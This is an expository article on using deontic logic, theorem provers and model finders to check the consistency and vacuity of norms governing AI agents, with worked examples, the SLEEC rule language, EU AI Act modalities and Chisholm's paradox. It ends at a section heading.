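# Checking the norms of AI agents with deontic logic: consistency, vacuity and counterexample search

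## What it means to check an AI agent's norms

A norm is a statement that an agent must, must not or may do something, possibly under a condition. Companies govern their AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by reading files, sending messages and operating other software) with norms such as "the agent may read customer records", "it must not pass them to outsiders" and "it must report a leak". Norm checking uses software to look for logical faults in a norm set, which is all the norms meant to govern one agent. Two norms may contradict each other, a norm may have a condition that can never arise, or the norms may not imply a safeguard that their writers took for granted. Such faults are easy to miss in a long list of English sentences, but a program can find many of them before the agent first runs, if someone has written the norms in a formal language.

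The formal languages come from deontic logic, which studies what follows from statements about obligation, prohibition and permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the example of a borrowed car. If you have a duty to return a friend's car by noon, it follows that you have a duty to return it and that you are not permitted to keep it past noon. Inferences this small don't require software, but a working agent's norm set may contain dozens of interacting conditions, which make its consequences hard to work out by eye.

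### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Logicians write Op for "it is obligatory that p", Fp for "it is forbidden that p" and Pp for "it is permitted that p", where p stands for any statement that can be true or false. One of the three operators is enough to define the other two. The usual choice is to start from O, with the sign ¬ for "not":

- Fp = O¬p
- Pp = ¬O¬p

So p is forbidden when its absence is obligatory, and permitted when its absence is not obligatory. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1956), in *Deontic Logic*, started from permission instead and reached the same relations. Permission in this sense is only the absence of a prohibition, and does not include the freedom to abstain. In von Wright's example, a passenger in a smoking compartment may smoke and may also refrain. He calls such acts indifferent, and points out that an obligatory act is permitted without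 being indifferent.

For checking, a norm is machine-readable when it is a formula built from symbols by fixed rules, with a definite condition under which it is true. An English instruction in an agent's prompt does not qualify, even though a language model can process it, because the wording may leave open what counts as a violation and no fixed procedure computes what follows from it. Engineers often prefer to write norms in a rule language closer to English and have a program translate them into formulas.

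A command such as "Do not disclose records" is neither true nor false, so it is unclear how logic, which studies how the truth of some statements guarantees the truth of others, can apply to it. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* traces this puzzle to Jørgen Jørgensen's work of 1937 and describes a common response. An official who says "You may park here for one hour" can create a permission, whereas a passer-by who says the same thing reports a permission that already exists, and that report can be true or false. The formulas in a norm checker are best read as reports, so Op means that p is obligatory under a norm someone has already laid down.

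A small example will make the rest concrete. An agent handles customer records for a company. Let d stand for "the agent discloses a customer record" and n for "it sends the customer a breach notice". Three norms govern it:

- N1: the agent must not disclose a customer record.
- N2: if it does not disclose a record, it must not send a notice.
- N3: if it discloses a record, it must send a notice.

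N2 spares customers false alarms. N3 is a contrary-to-duty norm, which means that it applies only after the agent has broken another norm, in this case N1. Lawyers will recognise the pattern. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, in *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure*, take a similar trio from data protection: process personal data lawfully, erase data after unlawful processing, and keep the data if the processing was lawful. (The duty to keep the data comes from an agreement with the customer, the rest from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.)

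In symbols, N1 is O¬d, or equivalently Fd. N2 and N3 each contain an "if". The simplest deontic logic can express this "if" in more than one way, but none of those ways works well once the agent has disclosed a record.

### Consistency, idle norms and obedience

"Checking the norms" can refer to three questions that are useful to separate: whether the norms are consistent with one another, whether each norm has any effect, and whether the agent obeys them.

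A norm set is consistent when all its norms and the domain theory can be true together. The domain theory is the formal statement of the facts and definitions that the norms presuppose. Suppose a second department adds a norm requiring the agent to disclose a record if a customer's lawyer requests it. This norm is consistent with N1 because there are possible situations in which no lawyer requests a record. The conflict appears only when the checker also assumes that a request has arrived. Whoever runs the check must therefore decide which circumstances to assume, and a pass without any assumptions is weak evidence.

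A norm can be consistent with the rest of a set and still add nothing to it. It is redundant if it already follows from the other norms, and vacuous if it holds without constraining or allowing anything. N3 would be vacuous if the company had removed every way for the agent to disclose a record. In *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014) describe a test for redundancy called independence checking, and recommend it for finding out whether new norms add anything to an existing set.

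Both checks need only the norms and the domain theory, so they can run before the agent exists. Checking obedience also requires evidence of what the agent does, which may be a log of its past actions, a description of its program, or a single action it is about to take. *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes an architecture for the last case, in which a planner proposes an action and a separate reasoner checks it against the explicit norms before the system carries it out.

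A good answer to one question doesn't settle the others. An agent can have no violations of a norm simply because the norm never applied to it. If obligations contradict each other, no agent can fulfil them all, however well its developers trained it. An agent can also ignore its norms even when the norm set has no faults.

### Standard deontic logic

Modern deontic logic dates from 1951, when von Wright published the first version of his paper in the journal *Mind*. Ernst Mally had proposed a system in 1926, but it lost the difference between what ought to be and what is the case. Von Wright's letters stood for types of act, such as theft, so OA was a sentence but A alone was not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *von Wright's 1951 System and SDL* explains. His successors let the letters stand for whole statements, so one formula can describe a violation: d ∧ O¬d, "the agent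 discloses a record and it is obligatory that it does not". Researchers began applying automated provers, which are programs that search for proofs, to deontic logic mainly in the 2010s. Furbach and colleagues knew of only a few provers dedicated to deontic logic, so they translated its standard system into the input format of Hyper, a general-purpose prover. Benzmüller's group put several deontic logics into Isabelle/HOL, a widely used proof assistant. Even in 2019, Benzmüller and colleagues judged that researchers had done comparatively little work on applying theorem provers to normative reasoning.

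Standard deontic logic (SDL) is the simplest of these systems and the benchmark for the rest. It adds the operator O to propositional logic, which has signs for "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). The formula p → q is false only when p is true and q is false.

The meaning of O depends on possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be, and in the running example it fixes whether each of d and n is true. Some worlds are ideal relative to a given world w, meaning that every obligation in force at w is fulfilled in them. An ideal world can still be bad in other ways, for example if the company is bankrupt and its customers are miserable.

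McNamara (2010), in *Kripke-Style Semantics for SDL*, gives the exact definition. A structure for SDL consists of a non-empty set W of worlds, a relation R that links each world to the worlds that are ideal relative to it, and an assignment V that fixes at which worlds each basic statement is true. (McNamara writes A for the relation.) The truth conditions are then:

- Op is true at w if and only if p is true at every world that is ideal relative to w.
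- Pp is true at w if and only if p is true at some world that is ideal relative to w.

Pp is defined as ¬O¬p, so it is true at w when ¬p is false, and p therefore true, in at least one of the ideal worlds. Fp is true at w when p is true in none of them. None of these conditions depends on whether p is true at w itself, so in SDL an obligation can hold even when it is broken.

One can also present SDL as a system of proof. It contains every tautology of propositional logic and the rule of modus ponens (from p and p → q, infer q), and adds two axioms and a rule of its own:

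- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- D: Op → ¬O¬p
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, then Op is a theorem.

K lets us combine obligations. Suppose we formalize N2 as O(¬d → ¬n), an obligation to make the conditional true. Then K and N1, which is O¬d, together yield O¬n, which means the agent must not send a breach notice. Neither norm states this prohibition unconditionally, so deriving it can show the norms' author a consequence they did not expect.

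Necessitation makes every tautology obligatory, for instance that the agent either discloses a record or does not. This is odd but harmless in itself, since nobody can fail to comply. Von Wright nevertheless rejected the principle and held that a tautologous act is not necessarily obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the rule as a convenience that few have cared to defend on its merits. Combined with K, the rule makes every logical consequence of an obligatory statement obligatory too, which leads to several of the paradoxes of deontic logic.

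D matters most for consistency checks because it rules out anything being both obligatory and forbidden. By the definition of P, it is equivalent to Op → Pp, so whatever is obligatory is permitted. D corresponds to the requirement that the relation between worlds be serial, meaning that every world has at least one world that is ideal relative to it.

D holds if every world has at least one world that is ideal relative to it. If Op is true at w and v is ideal relative to w, then p is true at v, so ¬p is false at v and O¬p is false at w. D fails if w has no ideal world. "p is true at every ideal world" and "¬p is true at every ideal world" are then both true because there are no exceptions, so Op and O¬p both hold at w. At such a world everything is both obligatory and forbidden, and nothing is permitted. A consistency checker that left D out would pass any collection of obligations and prohibitions,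 however contradictory, because they are all true at a world with no ideal worlds.

Von Wright defended the equivalent of D as his Principle of Permission, which says that any act is permitted or its negation is. Denying it would allow an agent to be forbidden to act in any way at all. He admitted that logic alone does not settle the point and appealed to ordinary language, in which people refuse to call the same act both obligatory and forbidden. Critics answer that people get into this position when they make incompatible promises to two friends. Even so, anyone checking norms has a practical reason to keep D, since it turns a direct conflict between obligations into a contradiction that software can detect.

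SDL omits a further principle, Op → p, because what is obligatory may not happen. The principle holds if O is read as necessity, since whatever is necessary is true.

### Models and countermodels

A set of statements is satisfiable if some structure contains a world at which all of them are true. That structure, with that world marked as the actual one, is a model of the statements. A norm set is consistent if it has a model under the chosen logic and domain theory. A statement is valid if it is true at every world of every structure. D is valid in SDL. N1 is satisfiable but not valid, since a company could have no such norm. A claimed inference holds exactly when it has no countermodel, which is a model of the premises in which the conclusion is false.

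Here is a model of N1 with two worlds, of which a is the actual one.

| World | d (agent discloses a record) | n (agent sends a notice) | Worlds ideal relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | true | true | b |
| b | false | false | b |

Every world has a world that is ideal relative to it, so this is a legitimate SDL structure. The only world ideal relative to a is b, and ¬d is true at b, so O¬d is true at a. N1 is in force in the actual world and is satisfiable.

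The same table shows that N1 does not guarantee privacy, because O¬d does not imply ¬d. At a, O¬d is true but ¬d is false, because the agent has disclosed a record. This structure is the smallest possible countermodel. Every world needs an ideal, so the only world in a one-world structure must be its own ideal, and O¬d can be true there only if ¬d is also true. A search that stopped at one world would therefore find no countermodel and might leave the impression that the inference from O¬d to ¬d was sound.

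Adding Op → p as an axiom would make the inference valid, but it would also make N3 vacuous. N1 would then imply ¬d, so the agent could not disclose a record in any model, and the condition of N3 could never hold. The axiom assumes that the agent always obeys, whereas the company wrote N3 for cases where something goes wrong.

A structure can also make obligations true that don't follow from the norms. In the table, O¬n is true at a because n is false at b, although N1 does not mention notices. Von Wright's own decision procedure shows what N1 settles. Two basic statements give four combinations of acts: disclose and notify, disclose without notifying, notify without disclosing, and neither. Each combination is either permitted or not, which gives sixteen possibilities, and the Principle of Permission rules out the one in which nothing is permitted. N1 leaves three of the remaining fifteen,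 those in which no combination with a disclosure is permitted. Sending a notice is obligatory in one of them, forbidden in another and optional in the third, so N1 entails nothing about notices. Adding O(¬d → ¬n) leaves only the possibility in which notices are forbidden, which agrees with the derivation from K.

### What a prover and a model finder each answer

Tables like this soon become too large to manage. Ten basic statements have 1,024 combinations, and the number of ways to permit some combinations and not others has more than 300 digits. The two kinds of checking software search selectively instead. A theorem prover looks for a derivation of a conclusion from premises. A model finder looks for a structure in which given statements are true, usually a finite one up to a size limit.

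One structure is enough to show that a norm set is consistent, or that a conclusion does not follow from it. Showing that a conclusion does follow means covering every structure, and there are infinitely many. A proof does this in finitely many steps, which is why checking uses proofs as well as structures. McNamara records that SDL is sound and complete, which means that its theorems are exactly the statements that are valid in its structures. Every claim about what follows from a finite norm set in SDL therefore has either a proof or a countermodel.

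| Question | What a prover can find | What a model finder can find |
|---|---|---|
| Can the norms hold together? | A derivation of a contradiction: no | A model of all the norms: yes |
| Does the expected consequence follow? | A proof: yes | A countermodel: no |
| Is this norm redundant? | A proof of it from the other norms: yes | A countermodel: no |

The rows are closely related, because a conclusion follows from some premises exactly when the premises and the negation of the conclusion are unsatisfiable together. Furbach and colleagues use this to compare ethical codes for two hospital robots. One robot can terminate a patient's life support and the other can delay pain medication; the best outcome is that neither happens. A code that only forbids the delay does not secure that outcome. A stricter code also forbids the termination. To test the stricter code, the researchers combine it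 with the statement that some ideal world lacks the best outcome, and Hyper can establish that the combination is unsatisfiable. This shows that the best outcome holds in every ideal world and is therefore obligatory, just as N1 makes privacy obligatory without securing it. It does not show that the best outcome will come to pass, although the researchers describe the question that way.

When a prover finds no proof or a model finder finds no model, the question usually remains open. The prover may have run out of time on a conclusion that does follow, and the model finder may have stopped below the size of the smallest model. For propositional SDL, a program can in principle always reach a verdict. That guarantee is lost in richer languages that quantify over customers, records and times, and Benzmüller and colleagues consider it unclear whether regulations can always be expressed without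 such languages. In practice the two kinds of tool complement each other. When Benzmüller's group ran three queries on their data-protection example, which is written in a different deontic logic, provers confirmed within milliseconds that the data must be erased. The provers failed on the other two queries, but the model finder Nitpick produced countermodels for both.

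## Write the norms in a form a machine can check

Provers and model finders take formulas as input, but companies write their policies in English. Someone has to choose a notation, define the terms and decide what the English means. A fuller version of N3, the records agent's duty to report its own leaks, reads: "After disclosing a customer record, the agent must send the customer a breach notice within 72 hours, unless the police have asked the company to wait; if it misses the deadline, it must alert the privacy officer within an hour."

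### One policy sentence in three notations

As a SLEEC rule, the sentence looks like this:

```
when DiscloseRecord then SendNotice within 72 hours
     otherwise AlertOfficer within 1 hour
unless policeHold
```

SLEEC is a rule language for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, close enough to English for lawyers and philosophers to read. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) describes its syntax. A rule begins with a trigger, which is an event, sometimes with a condition. The response is an event that must occur by a deadline or, if preceded by "not", must not occur before the deadline. If the rule gives no deadline, the response is due at the same moment as the trigger. "Otherwise" introduces a fallback, whose time limit starts when the first deadline passes. "Unless" introduces an exception, called a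 defeater. Names that start with a capital letter stand for events, which happen at an instant, and names that start with a lowercase letter stand for measures, which are values the agent can look up, such as whether a police request is in force.

The English clause "unless the police have asked the company to wait" could lift the duty to send a notice or forbid sending one, and the formal rule has to specify which. The rule above only lifts the duty, because its defeater has no response attached. To forbid the notice, it would have to end with "unless policeHold then not SendNotice within 72 hours". A rule can have several defeaters, and if more than one of their conditions is true, the outermost of those applies.

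Before checking a rule, software can remove a defeater by moving its condition into the trigger: "when DiscloseRecord and not policeHold then …". This form shows that policeHold counts only at the moment of disclosure. If the police request a hold the next day, the rule still requires the notice. A company that wants a late request to count must write another rule.

SLEEC cannot express a permission such as "the agent may read customer records", because its rules can only require or forbid events. The nearest substitute is a purpose, a goal that the whole rule set must leave achievable. N1 is also awkward to write, because it is a standing ban and every SLEEC rule needs a trigger. Events also don't identify the customer involved. If the agent leaks two customers' records on Monday and sends one notice on Tuesday, the rule counts as fulfilled for both leaks, because it requires only that some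 SendNotice event follow each disclosure in time.

A second notation draws on ontologies, which are formal vocabularies of classes and the relations between them. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) presents AgenticRei, a system in which an organisation states its agents' norms in OWL, the Web Ontology Language. The policy language builds on an earlier framework called Rei. A simplified sketch, with property names chosen for readability, might be:

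```
NotifyCustomer    is an     Obligation
                  actor     RecordsAgent
                  action    SendBreachNotice
                  after     Disclosure
                  deadline  72 hours
WaitForPolice     is a      Dispensation
                  waives    NotifyCustomer
                  when      PoliceHold
EmailToOutsider   subclass of  Disclosure
```

A dispensation waives an obligation that would otherwise stand, which is the weaker reading of "unless". The last line makes emailing a record to an outsider a kind of disclosure, so any policy rule about disclosures also applies to such emails. The language also has permissions, prohibitions, and meta-policies that set the order of precedence when policies conflict.

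According to *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, this is more than current production engines offer. XACML, Rego and Cedar, which organisations use to control access to software and data, handle only permissions and prohibitions. They don't track an obligation from its creation to its fulfilment, waive one in special circumstances, resolve conflicts through meta-policies or reason over class hierarchies. (XACML does have "obligations", but these are instructions to carry out along with an access decision, and the engine doesn't track a 72-hour duty to its end.) The paper supports its claim with example policies, so the claim is about what one can write, not how often companies need it.

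The ontology notation has a weakness for checking norms, because "Obligation" in the sketch is the name of a class and lacks the truth conditions of the operator O. OWL does not rule out an action that is both obligatory and forbidden, so the policy engine has to do so. AgenticRei's engine also works while the agent runs, checking whether each tool call or message is allowed at that moment rather than whether the agent's norms could ever conflict.

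The third notation is a deontic formula. Let h stand for "the police have asked the company to wait" and a for "the agent alerts the privacy officer". The norm then becomes a pair of conditional obligations:

- O(n / d ∧ ¬h)
- O(a / d ∧ ¬h ∧ ¬n)

O(q/p) means "q is obligatory given p". Logicians introduce this two-place operator as a primitive because combining O with → gives poor results. The first formula contains the duty and its exception, and the second contains the fallback, which is itself a contrary-to-duty norm. Both deadlines are now part of what the letters mean, so n must mean "the agent sends a notice within 72 hours". Expressing the deadlines separately would require a logic with operators for time, and telling customers apart would require quantifiers. But the same language can also express permissions, and a prover can work out what the formulas imply.

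### From principles to rules

None of these notations helps to decide which norms the agent should have. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a five-stage process for turning published principles and laws into specific rules that an agent can be shown to follow.

| Stage | Who does the work | What it hands on |
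|---|---|---|
| 1. Capabilities | The development team, with prospective users and carers | An informal list of what the agent can perceive and do, with use cases |
| 2. Elicitation | Ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users | SLEEC rules, with the reasons for them |
| 3. Checking the rules | Software finds the faults, and the people from stage 2 decide on repairs | A corrected rule set |
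| 4. Implementation | Developers | An agent trained on cases of compliance and violation, with guardrails that apply the rules as it runs |
| 5. Verification | Engineers, with a model checker or theorem prover | A proof that the design complies, or a counterexample |

Stage 1 covers both capabilities that create a need for norms and capabilities the agent needs to obey them. For example, a camera raises questions of privacy, and an agent with a duty of care needs a way to call for help. The records agent's access to email creates a need for norms, and its ability to send breach notices is necessary for obeying them. Our SLEEC rule also works only if the agent can find out whether a police request is in force. If it can't, the company must add that capability or rewrite the rule.

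Most of the judgement comes in stage 2. The participants identify a principle, choose a proxy for it (something concrete that stands in for it), link the proxy to a capability and then write the rule. Calinescu and colleagues illustrate this with ALMI, a prototype robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. To respect autonomy, the robot asks for assent. One of its rules requires it to call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, but forbids the call if the person does not assent. An unconscious person can't assent, so the rule would prevent the robot from calling for help when that person needs it. A check in stage 3 exposes the problem. To fix the rule, the robot must be able to detect whether the person is responsive. It lacks this capability, so the team returns to stage 1.

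If the team cannot complete a stage even after going back, it stops the process and does not deploy the agent. Calinescu and colleagues regard this as a good outcome. Their evidence does not support their further claim that only their approach can ensure that an agent acts as a human following the applicable norms would. They show the stages on one care robot and survey existing tools for most of the stages, but they don't compare the whole process with any alternative.

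### The domain theory

Suppose the company has these two rules:

```
when AuditRequest then EmailRecordOutside
when AuditRequest then not DiscloseRecord
```

A person sees the conflict at once, because emailing a record to an outside auditor discloses it. But a checker treats "email" and "disclose" as unrelated symbols, so it will construct a situation in which the agent emails the record and discloses nothing, and report that the rules are consistent. The missing information belongs in the domain theory, which may include definitions (what counts as disclosure), exclusions (an account cannot be both open and closed) and facts about order (the agent cannot send a file before opening it).

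In deontic logic, consistency also depends on where the added fact holds. Let e stand for "the agent emails a record to an outsider", and suppose the norms include both Oe and O¬d. If we assume e → d only in the actual world, the norms are still consistent, because an ideal world may contain the email without the disclosure. If we assume e → d in every world, no ideal world can satisfy both e and ¬d. Axiom D guarantees that at least one ideal world exists, so the norms are inconsistent, as they should be. We must therefore assume definitions in every world, and particular facts, such as the arrival of an audit request today, only in the actual world.

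Writing out the domain theory by hand is slow, and people tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them. Feng and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-4, to supply the missing relations. They gave it the names of an agent's events and measures, with a definition and an example of each type of relation. Events may exclude one another, be equivalent, or occur in a fixed order, and one may be a special case of another. The last type links email to disclosure, and would be written "EmailRecordOutside hypernym DiscloseRecord". In early trials the model found too many relations, so the researchers added examples to the prompt. They also dropped the model's confidence scores, which looked arbitrary, and had it give a justification before its verdict. A program then derived further relations from the answers, asked the model again about doubtful ones, and discarded enough relations to leave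 a consistent set, which people then reviewed.

The researchers tried this on nine existing rule sets, for systems ranging from a hospital triage robot to an autonomous car. Earlier work had checked all nine assuming that the symbols were independent. The model proposed 103 relations, and a majority of the reviewers (an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist) accepted 53. Of these, 27 were pairs of events that cannot happen together. Adding the accepted relations revealed 13 new faults: seven redundant rules and six that lead to a conflict whenever they apply. The review took 4 to 30 minutes per system.

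That is a good result for half an hour, but the faults were unevenly spread. Nine of the 13 came from the triage robot, and six of the nine systems yielded none. None of the accepted relations was of the "special case" type, so the study offers no evidence that the method would find the link between emailing and disclosing. The study also didn't measure how many true relations the model missed, and a missed relation can leave a conflict undetected. The reviewers were also co-authors, although the team kept them apart from the people who developed the method.

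In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had two pairs of specialists write new rules for a robot that assists people with dementia. A lawyer and a doctor, who had guidance on eliciting norms but no automated checks, wrote 57 rules containing 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. A philosopher and a psychologist used the full method to write 26 rules and resolved every fault the checker found, but they took at least twice as long. The pairs also differed in profession, so one can't attribute the whole difference to the checks. Reviewers in this experiment accepted 64 of the model's 145 suggested relations, so human review remains essential.

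Later work has focused on the people who write and repair the rules. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool for writing and debugging SLEEC rules, with an improved interface that four specialists from different fields tried out. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a language model to explain a checker's counterexamples in plain language. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) applies the framework to a robot that helps people dress, from eliciting the norms to verifying the robot's design.

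### Modalities in the EU AI Act

Company policies often derive from legislation, which is harder to formalize than a short list of rules. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) examines what a logic would need to represent the European Union's main law on AI. Lawniczak and Benzmüller read the Act several times, each time with a different focus, and listed the kinds of modality they found. A modality is a way of qualifying a plain statement, for example as obligatory, believed or past. The paper gives no frequencies, so we can't work out from it what share of the Act a particular logic would cover.

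The basic norms are easy to recognise. "Shall" usually marks an obligation, "shall not" a prohibition, and "may" or "is empowered to" a permission. Translators need care with "shall", which in a legal text sometimes creates or defines something instead of imposing a duty. The Act also contains contrary-to-duty obligations, duties of particular parties, beliefs, relations in time, exceptions and vague terms such as "strictly necessary".

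One sentence often combines several of these. Article 20 requires providers who consider, or have reason to consider, that a high-risk system they have put on the market does not conform to the Act to take corrective action immediately. The duty falls on one kind of party, depends on what that party believes, presupposes that something has gone wrong and must be met at once. The belief matters because a provider may be mistaken about whether its system conforms. Our rule for the records agent is cruder, since its time limit starts at the disclosure itself, even if the agent does not know it has leaked anything.

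Lawniczak and Benzmüller match each kind of modality with a logic:

| In the Act | Candidate logic |
|---|---|
| Obligation, prohibition, permission | SDL |
| Contrary-to-duty obligation | A logic with conditional obligation, such as Carmo and Jones's or Åqvist's system E |
| Duties of particular parties | STIT logic, whose central operator means "this agent sees to it that" |
| Belief | Epistemic logic |
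| Time | Temporal logic |
| Exceptions | Non-monotonic logic, in which new information can cancel a conclusion |
| Vague terms | Fuzzy logic, which has degrees of truth |

A logic for the whole Act would have to combine all of these, and the first experiments suggest that this would be difficult. SDL and Carmo and Jones's logic handled the selected passages well, including Article 5 on prohibited practices. But the model finder Nitpick could not find any model of a richer logic that covers time and agency, probably because all of that logic's models are infinite, which would make the logic unsuitable for consistency checks that depend on finite models. This is a reason for a norm checker to use the simplest logic that can express its norms, and to record what the translation leaves out.

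The analysis also shows how easily a translation can go wrong. Lawniczak and Benzmüller fitted Article 20 to the standard pattern for contrary-to-duty obligations by writing that if a system complies, its provider must not take corrective action. They acknowledge in a footnote that "need not" might be better. "Must not" is a prohibition, while "need not" only denies an obligation, so a prover will derive different conclusions from the two. N2 may have the same problem, since it forbids a breach notice when there has been no breach.

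### Translation by language models

Language models can draft a formal norm in seconds, but they make mistakes even in sorting rules into obligations, prohibitions and permissions. In *PolicyKG* (2026), a language model without task-specific training sorted 443 rules from institutional policies and got 86.9% right. A simple statistical classifier, trained on labelled rules from the same collection, got 90.3%. The language model was weakest on permissions. It recognised only 65.3% of them and labelled 22 of the 75 as obligations, probably because "may" can express permission ("staff may work from home") or possibility ("delays may occur"). This is a serious error for a norm checker, because the false obligations can produce conflicts that the policy does not contain.

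Whole formulas are harder to score than labels because a model may choose its own names for events, so a correct translation can look very different from the reference answer. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), a study of another family of logics, gives this as a reason for using a language model as the judge instead of a formal test of equivalence. Such judges can be unreliable. In *FOL-Proof* (2026), three models voted on whether translations into first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some", without deontic operators) were correct. The majority was right in 77%, 74%, 74% and 29% of cases on four benchmarks. With correct and incorrect translations weighted equally, it scored between 52% and 62% on all four, where guessing would score 50%. These benchmarks don't contain norms, and stronger judges might do better, but a translated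 norm set needs other checks besides a second model's judgment.

Translating the same norm again may give a different result. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports that output varied even when the random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) were fixed. It evaluates each generated rule on syntax, meaning, deontic type, preconditions and choice of names, in that order, and a rule that fails one check also fails all later ones. Human reviewers could sensibly follow the same order, since there is little use in discussing the exceptions to a duty if it should have been a permission.

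The target logic also affects the results. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) compares four logics on the same task. Each of its 103 cases consists of premises, a conclusion and an explanation connecting them, all in English, and 47 concern bioethics. A language model translates the case, the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checks the syntax and the consistency of the premises, and a prover tries to derive the conclusion. If the proof fails, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times. The table shows the share of cases in which the process reached a valid explanation, for two models from 2024.

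| Target logic | All cases: DeepSeek | All cases: GPT-4o | Bioethics: DeepSeek | Bioethics: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 42.7% | 39.8% | 14.9% | 12.8% |
| SDL | 76.7% | 77.7% | 68.1% | 76.6% |
| Åqvist's system E | 60.2% | 51.5% | 53.2% | 38.3% |
| Carmo and Jones's logic | 61.2% | 74.8% | 66.0% | 83.0% |

First-order logic did badly on ethics partly because it has no built-in link between obligation and permission. In SDL, axiom D implies that whatever is obligatory is permitted, whereas a first-order translation has to state this as an extra premise. The ranking was reversed on the ten common-sense cases, where first-order logic succeeded in 90% and 80% of them and SDL in 70% and 50%. The more expressive deontic logics also led to more malformed formulas. DeepSeek's syntax error rate was 19.4% with Carmo and Jones's logic and 7.8% with SDL.

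Farjami and colleagues count a case as a success when a proof goes through, even if the model changed the explanation to get there. SDL's high score therefore does not make it the right logic for norms or mean that more than three quarters of the translations were faithful. In one case, a patient badly confused by fever refuses a simple life-saving treatment, and the conclusion is that you ought to give it. GPT-4o, working in Carmo and Jones's logic, added the premise that the duty to promote the patient's wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. This is a reasonable moral view and it completes the proof, but it also settles the question at issue. A norm checker that worked this way could add a safeguard that the company forgot to write and then report that it was in place.

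## Handle obligations that arise when another is broken

Companies write contrary-to-duty norms because they expect agents to break other norms now and then. N3, which covers what the records agent must do after a leak, is one example, and a duty to recall a faulty product is another. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm showed that such norms are hard to express in deontic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* sets out his example in SDL. Jones ought to go to help his neighbours. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. In fact, he doesn't go.

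These four sentences can clearly all be true at once, and none of them seems to follow from the others. If a formalization loses either property, a norm checker will report a conflict or a redundant norm where the English has neither.

### Chisholm's paradox in SDL

Once the records agent has leaked a record, it is in Jones's position. N1 is the main duty, N2 applies if the agent fulfils it, and N3 applies if the agent doesn't. Chisholm's wording puts the first conditional inside "it ought to be that" and leaves the second outside. The matching translation of N2 is O(¬d → ¬n), and that of N3 is d → On. If we add the fact d, SDL yields a contradiction:

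1. O¬d (N1)
2. O(¬d → ¬n) (N2)
3. d → On (N3)
4. d (the agent has disclosed a record)
5. O¬d → O¬n (from 2, by K)
6. O¬n (from 1 and 5, by modus ponens)
7. On (from 3 and 4, by modus ponens)
8. ¬O¬n (from 7, by D)

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. Line 6 follows by deontic detachment, which derives an obligation from a conditional and another obligation. Line 7 follows by factual detachment, which derives an obligation from a conditional and a fact. Both rules look reasonable, and proposed solutions differ largely in which one they restrict.

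The contradiction disappears if we leave out line 4. All three norms are true in a single world that is its own ideal and in which the agent neither discloses a record nor sends a notice, so a consistency check on the norms alone will pass. But N1 and N2 give O¬n, D turns this into ¬On, and N3 then gives ¬d. The norms therefore imply that the agent does not leak records, which they shouldn't, because a policy about what the agent ought to do can't by itself prevent leaks.

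A checker will therefore detect the fault only if its input includes a violation. For every contrary-to-duty norm, it is worth rerunning the consistency check with the added fact that the agent has broken the main duty. Using a prover to test whether the norms imply ¬d takes equally little effort.

Giving up axiom D would remove the contradiction, and philosophers who believe in genuine moral dilemmas may want to give it up anyway. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that we could still derive both On and O¬n, although the English sentences don't seem to imply any dilemma. Both can be true only at a world with no ideal worlds, so a single leak would make everything both obligatory and forbidden.

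### Rewriting the conditionals

Perhaps the trouble comes from translating two similar sentences in different ways. SDL offers two places to put each O, which makes four combinations:

| N2 | N3 | Result once the agent has disclosed a record |
|---|---|---|
| O(¬d → ¬n) | d → On | Contradiction |
| ¬d → O¬n | d → On | Consistent, but N2 follows from d |
| O(¬d → ¬n) | O(d → n) | Consistent, but N3 follows from N1 |
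| ¬d → O¬n | O(d → n) | Consistent, but N2 follows from d and N3 from N1 |

O(d → n) follows from N1 because ¬d → (d → n) is a tautology. Necessitation gives O(¬d → (d → n)), and K then lets us derive O(d → n) from O¬d. The same steps give O(d → r) for any r, including ¬n. Written as O(d → n), N3 therefore has no more to do with breach notices than with deleting logs. In the other rewriting, ¬d → O¬n follows from d because a material conditional with a false antecedent is true.

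The resulting obligations are also wrong. In the second row, the agent correctly has a duty to send a notice, but O¬d and On combine into O(¬d ∧ n), an obligation to keep the record private and also notify the customer of a breach. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this problem, known as the pragmatic oddity, using a person who ought to keep a promise and apologise for not keeping it. For our company, it means a duty to send false alarms, which N2 was meant to prevent. In the third row, O¬n remains in force after the leak and nothing requires a notice. In the fourth, the norms neither require nor forbid a notice.

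A company that ran an independence check on the third version would find that N3 is redundant and might delete it, even though N3 is redundant only in the formulas and not in the policy itself. When software flags a contrary-to-duty norm as redundant, the translation is the first thing to suspect.

### Forrester's gentle murder

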